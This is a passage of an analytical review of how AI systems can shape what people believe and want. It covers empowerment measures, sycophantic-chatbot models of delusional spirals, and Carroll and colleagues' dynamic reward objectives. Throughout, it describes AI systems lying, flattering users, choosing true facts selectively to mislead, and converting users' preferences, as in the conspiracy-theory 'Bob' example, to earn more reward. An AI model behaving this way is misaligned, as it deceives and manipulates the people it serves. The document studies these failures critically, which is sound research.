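Here wₜ is the world at time t, and γ is the discount factor, which is close to 1 for someone who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Cannell claims this holds for a wide class of human values, though not all.

He also cites the saying that information is power. An agent that predicts the world badly will control it badly, so he expects an AI system that empowers people to help them gain knowledge. This suggests a reply to the corridor example. A misinformed person makes poor plans and the damage accumulates, so over a long enough horizon, a measure of control should penalise deception without a special rule against it.

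Some experimental evidence suggests that the horizon matters. Cannell describes a grid world in which Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an assistant to keep a leader's options open. With a short horizon, the assistant blocked the leader's path to keep it out of a tunnel that offered few choices. With a longer horizon, the assistant stepped aside, and the leader reached a large reward at the end of the tunnel. But this assistant helped by opening a door and getting out of the way, so the experiment doesn't test how a long horizon affects an assistant that can lie.

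In the corridor, channel capacity misses the lie even over a longer horizon. Over n days there are 4ⁿ possible sequences of rooms, which gives 2n bits. The lie doesn't change this number, because the person can still enter the workshop by turning the handle. Cannell describes the same weakness. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and channel capacity counts that money as already yours, even though you could never work out what to type. He suggests counting only the states that a person could realistically reach, given the limits of their reasoning. The measure could then penalise the lie, but it would need a model of what the person knows.

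A commenter on the post gave a more extreme example of this weakness. An AI system could force someone to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Every action would have enormous consequences, so the capacity would be huge, but the person couldn't use it to get anything they wanted. The same problem arises on a small scale with four unmarked doors. If each door reliably leads to a different room but the person doesn't know which, capacity is two bits. They find the room they want a quarter of the time, so their goal-attainment power is log₂(4 × (¼)²) = −2 bits.

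Effective empowerment penalises the lie and the true report by one bit a day each, so a longer horizon increases both penalties at the same rate.

The defence works better for goal-attainment power, which penalises the lie on the first day if the model includes the false belief. A longer horizon can shrink this penalty. Suppose someone who wants the workshop has a 10% chance each day of trying the handle anyway. Their power is about 1.01 bits over one day and about 1.83 bits over twenty, because by then they have probably discovered that the door opens. The smaller penalty is reasonable for a lie that one turn of a handle can expose, but many beliefs are harder to test. For example, Micky Small could only find out about her soulmate by going to the beach and waiting.

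The length of the horizon does not matter for the change of preference. The person could enter any room on any day for the rest of their life, so both channel capacity and goal-attainment power stay at their maximum.

### Would an empowering system change what people want?

Cannell expected this question and answered "Yes and no". He thinks an AI system could easily use "clever words" to steer people towards greater power, and that it might eventually try to change some aspects of their minds. But he expects such changes to be in people's long-term interest, since power helps them achieve whatever goals they have.

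One commenter asked Cannell to compare two cases. In the first, the AI system gathers resources on Monday and hands them over to a person on Tuesday to use for life. In the second, it brainwashes the person on Monday to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday on the person gathers the resources themselves. The commenter could not see how the formula would favour the first case over the second. Cannell replied that a system more capable than humans would do better to create the wealth itself than to turn the person into someone who could.

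That may be true, but it only concerns which method is easier. It doesn't show that anything in the formula counts against brainwashing. It also assumes that the system can act in the world as well as talk. If an assistant can only talk, changing the person may be its easiest method.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, compared a person's changing values to water running downhill. Each change alters the slope, so the water takes its own route and may collect in a nearby pond. He worried that empowerment leads every river to the same ocean. A system that aims to make someone powerful gives no weight to what they would use that power for. Its ideal would be a person who wants power for its own sake, whatever values they started with.

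Cannell answered that such a system has no incentive to change anyone's long-term values, because power is equally useful whatever those values are. He added that it would have to preserve the person's identity, or it would no longer be empowering the same person. Steiner doubted that this would protect much, because the system would treat identity as a constraint and be free to change everything its definition of identity left out. Cannell partly agreed, writing that without a mechanism to preserve identity, the system would favor people constantly sacrificing for the long term.

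The corridor table supports part of each position. For channel capacity and goal-attainment power, the value is two bits both before and after the change of preference, so Cannell is right that the change brings no gain, but it also brings no loss. If a system changes what someone wants by accident, or as an easy way to achieve something else that does raise the measure, the formula does not penalize the change.

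A third dispute concerned people who want less power. The commenter JenniferRM imagined deciding, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, that she had lived long enough. Cannell replied that a system devoted solely to her empowerment would not want her to give up. He later argued that this is the right result, using the example of a happy man, Bob, who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted help in this situation, and he would probably accept a cure even while suicidal.

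The example is persuasive, but its reasoning does not come from empowerment. Cannell compares what Bob wanted before the accident with what he wants after it, and distrusts the later wish because of what caused it. Empowerment has no term for Bob's preferences or their causes. An AI that maximizes Bob's empowerment would also resist his death if he had no tumour and had thought about his decision for decades.

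Stephen Zhao pointed out that people often give up control for ordinary reasons. For example, tourists board a submarine that takes them deep into the ocean, and environmentalists let others tie them to a tree. He concluded that human empowerment can conflict with what people want and is not safe to maximise. In reply, Cannell conceded that empowerment matches only the long-term part of people's values, which is why his title says "almost". He would have the system learn the short-term part from people. But then the system again needs to know what people want, which it may have influenced.

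### Human intent as a cause without causes

Cannell argues that because human values drift unpredictably, it is safest to keep all options open. This assumes that the drift happens independently of the assistant. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, find the same assumption across AI safety research and argue that it is wrong.

Mitelut and colleagues explain this with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the usual picture of alignment, people have intentions, and the task is to make the AI system's goals agree with them. That diagram has no arrows into human evaluation, as though nothing caused people's intentions. Mitelut and colleagues add arrows from society, biology and AI systems, which creates loops. People influence the system, which influences what they want, which influences what they ask of it next.

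Their criticism is of intent alignment, meaning systems that do what people intend, but the empowerment measures leave out the same influence of AI on what people want. Goal-attainment power gives each goal a fixed weight, and the theorem behind effective empowerment assumes a person who pursues one goal throughout. Kanwal and Tran apply the point directly to empowerment, writing that it "cannot be evaluated solely over external states" because an assistant's actions and the way it presents things affect beliefs and preferences.

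The missing arrow matters because a system can make outcomes agree with intentions by changing either the outcomes or the intentions. Mitelut and colleagues argue that a system that tries to satisfy many human preferences at once will come to favour the ones that are easy to satisfy and let the others fade. This can happen without the system seeking power or deceiving anyone. The people affected might not notice, because somebody can feel in control of their choices without being the source of them.

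One author's summary of the paper describes a simulation that illustrates the argument. A simulated person repeatedly chose among four actions that were equally rewarding in the long run, though the value of each drifted at random. A simulated AI system identified the action that was currently best, suggested it, and nudged its value upwards with a force only 1/200 as large as the random drift. By the end of 10,000 steps, the person was choosing a single action almost exclusively. The result was much the same when the system kept a fixed picture of the person's original values.

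Such a weak influence can matter because random changes mostly cancel out, while a steady push adds up. For example, 10,000 random steps of size 1, up or down, typically leave a net change of about 100. A push of 1/200 in the same direction at every step adds 50. In the simulation, the effect also reinforces itself because the system keeps favouring whichever action is ahead.

The result closely resembles the last row of the corridor table. The person ends up with one habitual choice, although the other three actions remain available. Their average reward is much higher than without the AI system, so an evaluation based on reward would count the outcome as a success.

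The simulation is weaker evidence about real people. Its author calls it relatively trivial. It uses the same number for an action's reward and for how much the person values the action, so it can't distinguish someone whose tastes have narrowed from someone who sensibly repeats the action that now brings the most reward. It supports the claim that a small, persistent influence can outweigh a larger random one, but not the paper's much stronger claim that systems aligned with human intent are bound to reduce human agency.

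Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to calculate their effect on agency separately from reward and to be penalised when a person loses goals. In the corridor example, this penalty could detect the change of preference, because the person loses three of their four goals. But the person also loses two goals after the true report. To avoid penalising honesty, somebody would have to decide that an empty workshop was never a worthwhile goal.

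A reader of the summary objected that agency needs no separate treatment because people value having good options, so a system that learned human values properly would learn to preserve those options. The author replied that human values are flexible and that biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shrink. If that is right, a system that can change what people value can also change how much they value having a choice.

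## How can a model represent the effect of an AI system on what a person believes?

The lie about the locked workshop lowered goal-attainment power only if the model of the person included the false belief. Predicting such an effect requires a rule for how a person's belief state, b, changes when an assistant tells them something. Most researchers start with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given evidence. The revised belief depends heavily on what the person assumes about how the assistant chose its words.

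### Updating a belief

Suppose a woman thinks that a vaccine is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and she reads news reports about it one at a time. If the vaccine is safe, 60% of reports are reassuring and 40% are alarming. If it is dangerous, 60% are alarming and 40% are reassuring. After one alarming report, Bayes' rule gives:

P(dangerous | alarming) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

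The numerator is the probability that the vaccine is dangerous and the report is alarming. The denominator is the probability that the report is alarming, whether or not the vaccine is dangerous.

Each alarming report multiplies her odds of danger by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each reassuring report divides them by 1.5. Two alarming reports make the odds 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. To become 99% sure of danger, she has to read 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones. If the vaccine is safe and she reads reports at random, the chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

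### Choosing which true facts to report

Now suppose she relies on a friend, who reads two reports a day and tells her about one. The vaccine is safe, but the friend distrusts it and always picks an alarming report if there is one. Both reports are reassuring on 36% of days, so she hears alarming news on the other 64%. That is more than a random choice would produce even if the vaccine were dangerous. Every report she hears is true, but if she believes that the friend chooses at random, she will be 99% sure that the vaccine is dangerous after 43 days on average.

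Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong about how the friend chooses what to pass on. If she knew the friend's habit, she would expect alarming news on 84% of days if the vaccine were dangerous and on 64% if it were safe. An alarming report would multiply the odds of danger by only about 1.31. A reassuring report would divide them by 2.25, because the friend shares one only when there is nothing alarming to report. If she updated this way, the same selected reports would lead her to the truth.

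### A conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, put a chatbot in the friend's place and let the user talk back. Each round of their model has four steps:

1. The user states a view, which the model draws at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
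2. The chatbot privately collects some data points, each of which favours one view or the other. In the simulations it collects two.
3. The chatbot replies with a claim about one of them.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

With probability π, the chatbot gives a sycophantic reply, making whichever claim most increases the user's confidence in the view she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise, it picks a data point at random and reports it truthfully. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π roughly between 50% and 70% for leading chatbots. If the user changes her mind, the sycophantic replies will support her new view, because the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular.

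A delusional spiral is a rise in the user's confidence in the false view over the conversation. Chandra and colleagues call it catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99% sure. Their simulated user starts out 50% sure, and the data are as informative as the news reports above. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

The first user is unaware of sycophancy and treats every reply as an impartial report. With an impartial chatbot, she almost never has a catastrophic spiral, as the 0.8% figure for random reports would suggest. The rate is already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reaches 50% at π = 1. At that point the replies only repeat her own view and carry no information about the vaccine, so she is as likely to become sure of the falsehood as of the truth.

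If p is her belief that the vaccine is dangerous, the next reply is alarming with probability πp + 0.4(1 − π). This exceeds one half when p is above a tipping point of 0.4 + 0.1/π. For π = 0.5, the tipping point is 60%, which she reaches after a single alarming reply. For π = 0.1, there is no tipping point, so the replies favour the truth on average whatever she believes, but a run of alarming replies is more likely than with an impartial chatbot.

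To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of fabrication, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented replies at random, regardless of the user's view. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above zero. The difference comes from the feedback, because the random chatbot does not repeat an invention more often as the user comes to believe it.

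### What the two remedies leave

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from stating falsehoods, though it still chooses whichever of its two true data points best supports the user's view. Another is to warn the user. She then knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic (π), so she estimates π during the conversation along with the safety of the vaccine. "Baseline" in the table means the rate with an impartial chatbot.

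| User | Chatbot | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Can fabricate | Above baseline from π = 0.1; 50% at π = 1 |
| Unaware | True facts only | Above baseline from π = 0.1; about 15% at π = 1 |
| Warned | Can fabricate | Much rarer; above baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, with a decline from 0.6 |
| Warned | True facts only | Much rarer; above baseline from π = 0.2 upwards |

The 15% comes from a direct calculation with the settings of Chandra and colleagues. On some days, a chatbot limited to true facts has none that support a false view, so the tipping point at π = 1 rises from 50% to about 71%. But the user can still pass it by chance, since three more alarming replies than reassuring ones make her 77% sure of the danger. After that, the selected facts tend to make her even more certain.

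The warned user usually learns roughly how sycophantic her chatbot is. If it nearly always agrees with her, she notices, and her belief stays close to 50%. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to handle because its replies contain real information. She is right to give them some weight, but in an unlucky conversation she mistakes agreement for evidence. Selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication, and Chandra and colleagues think this is why the truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the fabricating one.

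Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, limits the remaining risk for warned users. Someone who starts at even odds and correctly understands how the evidence reaches them will come to favour a falsehood by 99 to 1 in at most one case in 99. The warned user understands everything except the value of π, so the limit applies to her average risk over all the values she considers possible. That average can't exceed about 1%, although the risk for a particular value can.

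The claim that "even ideal Bayesians" are vulnerable therefore covers two different results. The effect is large for users who reason perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, and real but small for users who know its strategy. The smaller effect could still matter at scale. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

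Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulations and also found that a warning reduced delusion from about 45% to nearly zero at a high rate of sycophancy. He then simulated conversations between each user and a friend who had not used the chatbot. After ten rounds with an unwarned user of a fully sycophantic chatbot, the friend's belief differed by about 10% from what it would have been if the chatbot had been impartial. Warned users changed the friend's belief 85% to 95% as much as unwarned users did.

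Konigsberg's explanation is that warned users sound moderate, so their friends don't think to question them. But the friend in his model trusts warned and unaware users equally. His measure of the change may explain more, because it counts any departure from the impartial case, including knowledge that the friend never receives. A warned user who has learned nothing passes on reassuring and alarming facts equally often, and so does a group of unaware users if half are sure of the truth and half are sure of the falsehood. So the warned user may be failing to inform her friend rather than misleading them.

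### Confidence without progress

The vaccine example allows only two views. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give an argument that works for any number of hypotheses. Someone with initial evidence d₀ picks a hypothesis h* in proportion to how strongly they believe it, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example, d₁, of the kind that would be typical if h* were true. The person takes the example for an independent fact about the world and updates. Averaged over the hypotheses they might name and the examples they might receive, the result for every hypothesis h is:

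E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The average belief stays the same because the examples follow exactly the pattern the person already expected. But each individual's belief moves, and after many examples it settles on one hypothesis. If the initial evidence justified 30% confidence in a hypothesis, about 30 in 100 such people would eventually become nearly certain of it, whether or not it was true. Examples from the real world would instead lead all of them to the true hypothesis, provided it was among those they considered.

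Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, using a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

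Someone who guesses "increases by two" learns little from 8-10-12, which fits both their guess and the true rule. The sequence 2-8-14 fits the true rule but contradicts their guess. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups:

| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show sequences that fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
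| Run the task, with no guidance on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Show sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Show random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

A fifth group had a chatbot with instructions to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

People became more confident with the ordinary chatbot even though hardly any of them found the rule. The increase was statistically equivalent to that in the group whose chatbot was designed to confirm their guesses. Among people who never found the rule, confirming sequences raised confidence by 10.5 points and contradicting ones lowered it by 15.8. However, the ratings don't track confidence in a single belief, because people could change their guess between rounds and always rated the latest one.

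The evidence on discovery is more mixed. The difference between confirming and contradicting sequences could easily be due to chance. Random sequences did much better than the ordinary chatbot, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison, and 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, against 1.8% of the confirming group. Most people in the random group still failed to find the rule and mainly learned that their guesses were wrong.

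The experiment doesn't show why the ordinary chatbot had this effect. The chatbot may have learned in training that people reward agreement, or it may have treated a request for help as a request to check the guess. The task is also abstract and low-stakes, so the effect may differ in size for political or personal beliefs.

### People who are not ideal reasoners

Real people may enjoy agreement for its own sake, or learn in ways that Bayes' rule doesn't describe. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, build a liking for flattery into the user. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to a delusional view, so that L = 0 means even odds. If the user has no initial leaning, L changes over time as follows:

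dL/dt = aL − 2r · sinh(L)

The first term pushes the user's belief further in whichever direction it already leans. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. The second term pulls the belief back towards even odds with strength r. If a is below 2r, the belief returns to even odds. Above that threshold, even odds become unstable and the belief settles on one side. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, it settles at about 90% confidence in one view or the other.

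Ghosh and colleagues find that enough sound evidence can bring the user out of the delusion, but the amount needed depends heavily on the feedback. When the feedback parameter a rises from 1.5 to 2, the steady supply of contrary evidence has to be nearly three times as strong to remove the delusional resting point. If the chatbot selects evidence to suit the user, that evidence adds to the feedback instead.

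In this model, a user who is indifferent to flattery is immune to the feedback, while the warned user in Chandra and colleagues' model remains slightly vulnerable. Ghosh and colleagues chose their parameters for illustration and did not fit them to people, so they can't say whether typical users are above or below the threshold.

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) estimated people's learning rule from their behaviour. They studied people who control a robot using an internal model of how it moves, which may be wrong. This internal model can't be observed directly, but it affects the commands people give. Someone who underestimates the robot's inertia, for example, will give different commands from someone who understands it. The researchers assumed that people act almost optimally given their current beliefs. They trained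 a neural network to predict how the internal model changes after each movement, fitting it to make people's recorded commands as likely as possible.

The robot plans with an MDP whose state contains both the physical world (x in Kanwal and Tran's notation) and the person's internal model (b). The robot earns reward for bringing the person's model closer to the truth and loses reward for interfering with their commands.

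Twelve people provided data to fit the model, and ten others took part in the test. They steered a robot arm around four points on a table with finger gestures, while the software made the arm drift to one side. In the teaching condition, the arm followed a mixture of the person's command and its own plan. It exaggerated the drift at first so people would learn about it sooner. Their commands were significantly closer to optimal than when they learned alone, but they did not report better control or understanding in questionnaires. They had only about a minute per attempt, which may be too short to notice an improvement.

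The robot gave people a distorted picture of the drift, and their control improved. The truthful chatbot can make a person's belief less accurate by selecting which true facts to present. A rule against any misrepresentation by an assistant would therefore forbid the robot's lesson but allow the chatbot's selection of facts. A measure must compare the person's beliefs with the facts to distinguish the two cases.

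The fitted model describes an average learner and may fail for unusual people. If the researchers left out a bias that people have, such as short-sighted planning, the network will compensate by distorting its estimate of what people believe. Tian and colleagues warn that the robot could then influence people in unintended ways.

A more recent fitted model concerns chatbots. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely to do so, and this influence fades with time. They measure it in log-odds and count half-lives in messages from whichever party is under the influence:

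| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on them was weaker and lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which on average corresponds to about a tripling of the odds of another delusional message. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the person has started it.

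Removing the chatbot's influence on the person from the model made it fit the logs significantly worse. This is evidence for feedback in both directions, but it is based on the order of messages, and something outside the conversation could have affected both sides. The participants came mostly from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they don't represent users in general. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

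### What the models leave out

The chat logs suggest that the model of Chandra and colleagues is incomplete. Its chatbot responds only to the user's latest statement, so it would stop supporting a delusion as soon as the user expressed doubt. A chatbot that stays consistent with its own earlier messages could keep supporting it. The model also holds π constant, whereas real systems may adapt. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot adjusts its sycophancy according to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral.

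Chatbots also do more than report facts. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of chatbot messages told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and 36.3% summarised what the user had said. Neither kind of message has to include a data point about the world. A user might still treat praise as evidence, but a model of the user's beliefs would have to specify how much weight the user gives it.

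*Teacher Knows It Best* points out that earlier models of these spirals leave out influences other than the chatbot. In the vaccine example, if the unaware user also reads one random news report for every reply from a truthful but fully sycophantic chatbot, her tipping point rises from about 71% to about 92%. Someone who withdraws from friends and stops reading the news loses this protection.

An AI system's effect on what a person believes depends on how much they trust it, as well as on the evidence it gives them. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models how information spreads online when people see an AI system's credibility rating. Trusting a weak system too much left people less accurate than they would have been with no AI, while trusting a strong one too little only meant that they missed useful information. For example, someone whose own judgement is right 70% of the time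 might defer to a rating they believe is right 90% of the time. If the rating is actually right 55% of the time, they will do worse than they would have alone. The paper also found that real users behaved differently from rational Bayesian ones, so a model needs data on how much people actually trust a system.

All of these models need a correct answer to judge the person against, such as the safety of a vaccine or the true drift of a robot arm. In another simulation by Tian and colleagues, a person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, but only one had room. The robot was rewarded for doing the task with little interference, and its reward included nothing for changing the person's mind. It still pushed hard at the start, because a person who had come to want the right tray would need less help later. Tian and colleagues could call this assistance because they assumed that the robot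 knew the right tray. When an assistant changes what someone values, there may be no correct answer to give the assistant.

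## How can a model represent changing preferences, and which preferences should then count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any requests she makes for unhealthy food from then on. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

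An assistant trained to maximise Alice's later satisfaction may do best by soothing her worries about her health, because that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self, who gave the first instruction, might be horrified. To judge whether the assistant helped her, we have to decide which of her evaluations counts.

### A reward function for each state of mind

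An ordinary MDP has a single reward function, so it can't represent a disagreement between Alice and her later self. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It contains a set of world states s (Kanwal and Tran's x), a set of preference states θ, and a set of actions a that the AI system can take. One transition function moves both the world and the person:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

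The transition function gives the probability that the world will next be in state s′ and the person in state θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same delivery of fried chicken can have a low reward for Alice in January and a high one in June. An ordinary MDP is the special case with only one θ.

Here θ covers anything inside the person that affects their evaluation, including beliefs, moods and hunger. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current methods for learning rewards can't separate these factors. Someone who turns down breakfast because she has just eaten gives much the same signal as someone who has stopped liking breakfast. Where a model can separate beliefs from the rest of θ, Carroll and colleagues suggest judging every outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. That would address the lie about the locked workshop, but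 not the case of the person who came to love only the library, because that person believes nothing false.

Sometimes one policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, so nobody has to choose which θ should count. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the DR-MDP normatively ambiguous.

### Influence as a departure from inaction

People's preferences change without any help from AI, so a definition of influence needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare the system's policy, π, with a policy of inaction, π_noop. The system influences the person if

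P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

A system's policy influences a person's preferences if it changes the probabilities of the different courses those preferences might take, compared with the system doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it has this effect.

The definition includes side effects. If the designers reward a system purely for acting at random, and its random actions happen to change people, the objective still counts as creating an incentive to influence them. Narrower definitions include only influence that helps the system earn its reward. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because side effects can also do damage.

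Influence in this sense is neither good nor bad. Because θ includes beliefs, the true report about the missing piano and the lie about the locked door both influence the person. The definition identifies which changes need to be judged but doesn't provide a way to judge them.

It also depends on what counts as inaction. An assistant can stay silent, but a news feed always has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by readers' votes would probably show it, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Even under inaction, advertisers and friends would still influence a person.

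### When converting the user pays

The main example in the paper concerns Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows:

| Action | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
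| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which means that Bob scores each step according to his state of mind at that step:

Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. With two steps, doing nothing earns more, 20 compared with 0. With three steps, showing conspiracy theories earns 100 compared with 30, and with ten, it earns 800 compared with 100. So the system converts Bob whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, even though Bob strongly objects at the start.

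Carroll and colleagues made up these scores, so the example shows that such an incentive can exist but not how common it is. But the objective resembles the one behind recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, after any changes caused by earlier recommendations.

A defender of real-time reward could argue that the system is right to convert Bob if influenced Bob values conspiracy theories that highly, but this assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. Perhaps natural Bob should have given conversion a far worse score, in proportion to the number of steps he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. But then influenced Bob could raise his own scores, and the two could keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other forever.

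In another example from the paper, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state, and scores them at 25 and 20 in the other. The person prefers inaction by the same margin in both states. A system that maximises real-time reward will still influence the person at every step except the last, because both actions score higher in the second state. Over ten steps, this yields a total reward of 185, compared with 50 for inaction.

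### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible preference states, in a world without chance. The system has one action that moves the person from the first state to the second, and nothing can move them back. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after this change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will take that action.

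This is because the loss from making the change is limited, while the benefit keeps growing. If the system loses 1,000 points by persuading somebody and then gains one extra point per step, it recovers the loss after 1,000 further steps. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and it could be longer than any that designers use. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he reverts when the exposure stops.

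A short horizon can also make a system's choices worse, as with clickbait. Suppose a reader who trusts a news feed scores ordinary news at 5 and clickbait at 8, but one piece of clickbait leaves them disillusioned, and they score everything after it at 2. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait. Over ten steps, this earns 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 points, while ordinary news earns 50. A system that plans all ten steps will therefore show ordinary news until the last step, when it can switch to clickbait without lowering any later scores. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

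The effect of the horizon can also reverse more than once. In another example, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward eventually becoming negative. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A horizon that removes the incentive for one kind of influence may also create an incentive for another. For example, a horizon long enough for a feed to avoid clickbait may also be long enough for it to gain from addicting users, because addicted users watch more.

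It can even be hard to tell what horizon a system has. In 2016, YouTube picked each recommendation by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system optimized only one step ahead, but the watch time it predicted depended on what happened later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will end up with the same policy as one that plans for the long term.

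### Eight answers to the question of whose evaluation counts

Since no choice of horizon solves the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that give different answers to it.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Intuition | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, for that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards turning people into someone who gives higher scores |
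| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections, so a single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | A system gains nothing by changing preferences that it ignores | Can hold people to old preferences, or make their later selves miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The versions of the person that would have existed without the system, weighted by probability | People change anyway, and a system should allow for that | Gives up on improving on the natural course, and can still reward influence |
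| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter the course of θ | If influence is impossible, real-time reward is safe | Forbids helpful influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | A system that ignores the future won't plan to change anyone | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
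| Privileged reward | One chosen θ, for every step | Some version of the person, perhaps a better-informed one, judges best | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | Every θ the person could reach | No version of the person should be worse off than without the system | Gives every version a veto, and often leaves only inaction |

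Some of these objectives roughly match current practice. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, which resembles final reward because an answer can win approval by changing the judge, for instance through flattery. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy fits this pattern. Learning a reward function once and then training a system on it for a long time is closer to initial reward. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, such as what counts as one step.

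Two more characters help test the objectives. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate living as one. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she will feel energised and will then want it to nudge her even when she is tired.

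The table shows whether each objective favours influence when Bob starts in his natural state, Derek is ambitious, the reader trusts the feed, Diana is tired, and the system has many steps ahead. The table omits privileged reward because its result depends on the choice of θ.

| Objective | Convert Bob? | Make Derek a poet? | Show clickbait? | Nudge Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Yes | No | Only at the last step | Yes |
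| Final | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No | Yes |
| Initial | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural-shifts | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time | No | No | No | No |
| Myopic | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No | No |

Under final reward, the system encourages Derek to keep writing until the last step, then stops so that he becomes ambitious again. His preferences at that point are used to judge his whole life, and because the ambitious Derek admires a poet's life, he approves of all the years that he hated while living them.

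Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only objectives that keep the system from converting Bob, making Derek unhappy or showing clickbait. They do this by having it do nothing in all four cases, which also leaves Diana on the couch.

### Reward lock-in

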